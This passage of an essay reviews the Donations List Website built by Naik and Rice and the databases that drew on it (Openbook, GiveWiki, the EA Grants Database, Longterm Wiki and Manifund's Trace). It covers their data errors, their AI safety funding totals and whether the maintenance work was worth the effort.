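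Two readers of his tutorial described how they used the website. One, a grantee, wanted to tell people outside effective altruism where the money for the work came from, so as not to seem evasive. People paid through an intermediary may not know this, and the website was the first source the grantee had found that let them trace the funding to its origin fairly accurately. The other reader used the website mainly to follow Open Philanthropy and called it "pretty valuable so far". That reader had also paid for $645 of Rice's work, exactly what Hurford paid in 2017, so the praise almost certainly came from one of the website's funders.

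### Citations

Most of the known citations are on Timelines Wiki, a collection of chronologies, and come from the Donations List Website's own makers. Rice wrote the first version of the wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and Naik later expanded it. The timeline cites a list titled "Open Philanthropy donations made (filtered to cause areas matching safety)" 29 times. This list is almost certainly the website's Open Philanthropy page, filtered by cause area. The timeline also cites similar lists for EA Funds and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative a total of five times.

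The grants cited this way include $32,000 for AI Impacts and $30 million for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave the OpenAI grant as general support in March 2017, and it is larger than the funder's recorded total for any one of CHAI, MIRI and FHI. Anyone adding up Open Philanthropy's AI safety donations therefore has to decide whether to count general support for an AI developer.

The timeline also wrongly gives the term of CHAI's first grant, of $5.6 million, as two years. Open Philanthropy's own page gives it as five. A reader who trusted the timeline would put the grant at $2.8 million a year instead of $1.1 million. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* gives the same amount and no term. Its July 2017 citation refers to a list filtered by "AI risk", whereas later citations use "safety" or "AI safety". Naik and Rice apparently renamed the cause in between, so an old link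 to the website may now return fewer grants.

Academic papers, news stories and Wikipedia articles seem to cite the website rarely, if at all. One likely reason is that a writer discussing a single grant can cite the funder's announcement instead. Most of the website's wider use has come from people who copied its data into their own databases.

### Openbook and GiveWiki

Rachel Weinberg launched *Openbook* in early 2023 with about 4,000 grants, most of them from Naik and Rice's data. Austin Chen had the idea, wrote some of the code and helped her debug it. Weinberg praised the data but thought the original website made it hard to find things, so she built a new one.

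The records were also out of date, so she and Chen added the previous year's grants from EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They removed some donations by the Gates Foundation and Buterin, partly because of their size and partly because they "weren't very EA". The launch post doesn't identify which of Buterin's donations they removed. This makes Openbook a poor source on his support for AI safety, since a gift missing there may still be on Naik's website.

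Visitors to Openbook could search by donor, recipient or cause, and each organization's page showed the grants it had received and made. An early commenter wanted to search by several criteria at once, for example to see all of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants. Naik's website already allowed much the same search, but only for people who knew to add the cause area filter to the page's URL.

Openbook had its own errors. Visitors found separate entries for the "Centre" and the "Center" for Effective Altruism, and two for the Against Malaria Foundation, one with its initials. Weinberg fixed these quickly. Such duplicates matter in any funding database because they split a recipient's total across entries, and each partial total looks plausible.

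Later in 2023, GiveWiki, a website that recommended AI safety projects to donors, combined the Donations List Website's records with data from the large funders and giving histories submitted by 36 donors. The combined data covered 220 donors and 88 projects. GiveWiki used evaluations of past projects to score each donor's track record, then scored projects by how much support they had from the donors with the best track records. This was meant to let people who knew little about AI safety follow donors who had chosen well before.

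The three highest-scoring projects were FAR AI, which does research on making AI systems trustworthy; the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva; and the Alignment Research Center. They scored 212 or 213, and 22 projects scored at least 186, so GiveWiki's makers thought the tenth project was probably only slightly worse than the first.

The ranking was also partly circular. Most of the data came from public sources, which mainly cover grants from funds and gifts to well-known organizations. GiveWiki's makers acknowledged that their top three were basically the projects most popular with grantmakers in effective altruism. A donor who followed the ranking would often be following Open Philanthropy indirectly. Records of individual gifts reduced this problem a little. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn together accounted for only 39 percent of the influence on the Center on Long-Term Risk's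 score of 209, and seven other donors accounted for the rest.

More than 50 donors, with over $700,000 to give between them, wanted to use GiveWiki's recommendations. There seems to be no public figure for how much they gave because of the recommendations.

### The databases of 2026

The EA Grants Database, which went online in February 2026, relies entirely on figures that large funders publish, not on Naik's data. Its developer can update it in seconds by running a script, so it is much easier to keep current than a database filled partly by hand.

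A script that reads only large funders' files misses any gift that those funders don't report. It would miss the six people who gave the AI Safety Camp about $16,000 between them. They appear in Naik's database because he and Rice collected individuals' donations as well as foundations' grants. Scripts can also misread the files they cover. An early visitor noticed that the smallest grants in the EA Grants Database all looked like processing errors, which the developer then fixed.

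Longterm Wiki copied far more of Naik's data than Openbook had. As of April 2026, the wiki's *Data Sources* lists 90,545 records from his database, 48 percent of the 189,281 that the wiki tracks. That total is the sum of its 14 sources, and some grants probably appear in more than one. The wiki also imports 40,400 grants directly from the Gates Foundation, 5,961 from the Ford Foundation and 2,714 from Coefficient Giving, three funders that Naik's database covers too.

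The wiki labels Naik's data "Fresh", meaning that the wiki took its latest monthly copy on schedule. The label doesn't show when Naik or Rice last added a donation.

Manifund released its own database, Trace, in August 2026. While working on projects such as their funder bulletin, its staff had often needed to know how much an organization had raised, and when. They knew of Openbook, Longterm Wiki, the EA Grants Database and Naik's website, but found none comprehensive enough. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, with more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003.

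Manifund calls Naik's website "a spiritual predecessor" and uses it as one of 23 active sources for Trace. At Naik's request, Trace repeats his warning that the data are preliminary. Because Trace collects grants from Coefficient Giving, EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Tallinn separately, Naik's data probably matter most for older donations and for individuals. Some individuals also have their own source, such as Jeff Kaufman, who publishes his donations.

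Trace differs from Naik's website in two ways that affect its totals. Naik and Rice assigned cause labels themselves, whereas AI assigns most of Trace's, and Manifund warns that these may be wrong. Trace also includes rough estimates for funders that don't report their grants. Manifund marks these as estimates and argues that a guess is more helpful than a blank. That is reasonable for judging the size of the field, since leaving out a large funder amounts to counting it as zero. But the $2.8 billion is therefore not a total of published grants, and it isn't directly comparable with a total from Naik's website.

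### Was it worth the work?

Later in 2023, after Openbook's launch, Naik received a retroactive grant of $2,500 through Manifund. It rewarded work he had already done, so he did not have to spend it on anything in particular. The grant was 58 percent of the $4,322 that Rice had earned from the website by the end of 2022. Weinberg, who argued for the grant, thought the amount was probably low for the hours involved but large enough to feel like a significant reward. She also hoped that rewarding useful projects afterwards would encourage people to start more of them.

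She argued that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had worked hard to be transparent, but that the public benefits more when their data are easy to find and appear alongside other funders' data. People seeking funding can see who has paid for similar projects, and grantmakers can check what an applicant has already received. She thought that if more openness hurt effective altruism's reputation, the reputation more or less deserved to suffer.

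Her best evidence is that she would probably not have built Openbook if she had needed to collect the data herself. Openbook is a direct effect of Naik and Rice's work, and the positive response to it on the EA Forum suggests that people wanted such a database.

She also gave two examples of people who changed their minds, but these are weaker evidence. The first is Naik, who by her account donated to animal welfare because it seemed from the data to be the most neglected cause. He knew the database better than anyone, so his case is little evidence of how it affects ordinary readers.

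The second is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He had recommended giving perhaps $200,000 to Slime Mold Time Mold, two pseudonymous bloggers who suspected that lithium, probably in drinking water, was causing the obesity epidemic. Weinberg credited Openbook with Yudkowsky's public change of mind. Yudkowsky did reverse his position. In an update at the top of *(briefly) RaDVaC and SMTM, two things we should be doing*, he explains that the bloggers were too bad at analysis to deserve further support. He refers readers to a Twitter thread and doesn't mention Openbook, though it may have started the discussion that changed his mind. Neither example concerns AI safety.

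Weinberg's main reservation was about the interface. She thought "almost all of the value is left on the table" unless someone made the data easier to use and analyse. Openbook was her attempt to do this. The request for a search that Naik's website already offered suggests she was right that the interface was a problem.

A commenter on Rice's tutorial called the website a huge amount of work for a "somewhat uncertain impact". Rice came closest to answering this when a reader asked whom the website was for. He said it was for people who think about effective giving, how money moves between nonprofits, and how decisions get made in practice. As evidence that such people existed, he listed several who had already compiled similar data for themselves, including Carey and Dickens. Participants at a June 2017 meetup called "What's Up With the Open Philanthropy Project?" had put together documents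 on some of the project's grants, apparently during the event. Naik had also used the data to answer other people's questions online.

These examples show that people were duplicating each other's work, which a shared database could reduce, but not that anyone gave money more wisely as a result. Rice said he would welcome outside funding for upkeep.

Keeping up with only the large funders would cost much less. Weinberg planned to spend at most about three hours a month updating Openbook. At the roughly $11.50 an hour Rice earned for his 2025 security fix, those 36 hours a year would cost about $414. She already had scripts for EA Funds and Open Philanthropy. She expected to enter some other grants by hand, such as those from the blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme, and called that work "super annoying". To stay within three hours, she would probably leave out the small donations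 that Naik and Rice had gathered from people's blogs.
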